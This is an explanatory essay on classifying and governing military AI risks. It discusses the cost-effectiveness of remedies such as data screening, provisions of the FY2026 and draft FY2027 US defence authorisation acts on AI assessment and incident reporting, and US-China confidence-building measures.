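To decide where to spend money, governments need to know what each remedy costs and achieves, as well as how highly each risk is rated. Cox argues that the categories of a matrix cannot be used to allocate resources effectively, partly because they leave out this information about remedies. Suppose a second check before every strike costs $8 million a year and prevents 4 units of harm, all in target identification. Screening the training data of a model that three capabilities share costs $4 million and halves the harm from poisoning in each, from 4 units to 2 in target identification, from 3 to 1.5 in decision support, and from 1 to 0.5 in logistics. The screening prevents 4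 units in total, or 1 per million dollars, compared with 0.5 for the second check.

An official responsible only for targeting would count 2 units of benefit from the screening, which is also 0.5 per million, and would see no reason to prefer it. Its advantage is visible only when the benefits along the row are added up. Adding them requires a common unit for dead civilians and missing spare parts, which raises Wall's question again about whose values set the ranking.

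### What US rules cover

Directive 3000.09 covers the weapons column of the consequence axis but leaves target identification and decision support without an equivalent rule.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, partly fills the gap. Several of its provisions deal with causes. Section 1512 requires a security policy on military AI, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and other suppliers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. That ban would not have helped when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, an American supplier. Among the provisions that deal with consequences,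 section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. A directive already covered that category.

Section 1533 is the broadest. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), sets four deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team under its chief AI officer to design a common way of assessing AI models |
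| 1 January 2027 | Name an organisation to lead on AI in each functional area |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |

It also has to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. The team will close at the end of 2030, after another part of the department takes over its duties.

The section uses both axes of the classification without naming them. The framework must include standards for performance, documentation, testing and security, which address the causes of failure. The team must also set the level of assessment according to the risk of the final use, which concerns the consequences of failure. Under this rule, the classifier could pass a light assessment for use in the depot and still need a much stricter one for use in the intelligence cell.

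The definition of a major system is a weak point because, among other conditions, at least 500 people in the department must use the system each year. A missile-warning model with 40 users would not qualify, however much harm it could do, while a widely used program for drafting personnel reports might. The framework would still apply to the warning model, but the law would not require an assessment by 2028. The timetable is also tight, since the Pentagon has seven months after the framework is due to assess every major system, and it now has eight suppliers of leading models to examine.

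An assessment also does not limit what a force may do with software that passes. In May 2026, a subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed such limits. Section 1513 would make the Pentagon update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" decisions about the use of force. The new policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and later audits. These changes would close the gap in the directive almost exactly. A Senate panel approved its own rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House proposal was not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the two chambers' negotiated text on 8 December.

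### Counting incidents

Section 1501 of the same House draft would create a single programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, which would provide some of the numbers that a matrix needs. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance, and near misses that could foreseeably have done significant harm. A vulnerability would be a weakness that could lead to such results, whether or not it had done so. The draft therefore separates events from their possible causes, much as the matrix's two axes do.

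Officials would sort each report by whether it needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For a department-wide problem, they would require a plan to correct it and proof that any fixes were in place before allowing the system to stay in use. The programme would also arrange access to logs and model information, which investigators need to tell a poisoned model from one whose training data didn't include snow.

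The draft would protect people from punishment if they report errors in good faith. This should bring in more reports, which could make the early figures misleading. If units make 100 errors a year and report 20 per cent of them, the department counts 20. If protection raises the reporting rate to 60 per cent while errors fall to 80, it counts 48, more than twice as many. The draft calls for annual reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031, and readers would have to compare units with similar reporting habits before deciding that one had worse software.

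### How far states share a classification

Sorting military AI by level of risk has some support in both the United States and China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called for a testing system based on AI risk levels, with "tiered and categorized management". In the US, Section 1533 ties assessment to the risk of the final use. But the two governments could still assign the same system to different risk levels.

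Governments also need to know how the other side defines its terms. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams decided that each country's experts would write their own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American definitions. Comparing the two lists reveals disagreements that a single compromise text could hide, but does not settle them.

In May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS). By then, CISS had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) still describes two superpowers that face the same risks but have no common rules.

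Wider diplomacy has not produced a list of risks that China and the United States both accept. Governments discussed responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and at the United Nations the same year. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries have stayed out of a declaration on the subject. China's stated position nevertheless includes human control of weapons, tiered management and a role for the UN.

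Kahl's proposals show how governments might use a shared classification. He suggests that the two sides agree on definitions of dangerous actions and compile a joint list of failure modes and incidents, sorted by Sisson's three measures. Each side would give notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems, and both would follow a standard procedure when such a system has unintended effects. In routine encounters between their ships or aircraft, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons. He also proposes a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command.

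Most of these steps concern consequences, and secrecy is a plausible reason. If an army tells a rival that its classifier fails in snow, the rival could paint its vehicles white to evade detection. Admitting that a drone crossed the border by accident reveals much less, because the rival has probably already seen the drone. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence may expose weaknesses or invite spying. His proposal on testing is consistent with this concern, since the two sides would exchange principles and descriptions of their procedures but not code. The existing agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons also did not require either country to describe a flaw in its software.

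This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has counted which subjects states avoid. Kahl's joint list of failure modes would also cover causes, though only in general terms.

Secrecy also makes a notification less convincing. A state that sent a drone over the border on purpose could call it a malfunction as well. Suppose a government believes that half of such flights are deliberate, and that the other side will claim an accident every time. The claim then tells it nothing, and the chance of an accident stays at 50 per cent. Now suppose the other side has to hand over flight records, which an honest state can always produce and a dishonest one can forge convincingly 20 per cent of the time. If the records look genuine, the chance that the flight was an accident is

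0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 per cent.

Sun similarly proposes that crisis channels include technical means of telling a real failure from a hostile act. But flight records might also show where the navigation software went wrong, so a state that wants a rival to believe its account of the consequences may have to reveal part of the cause.
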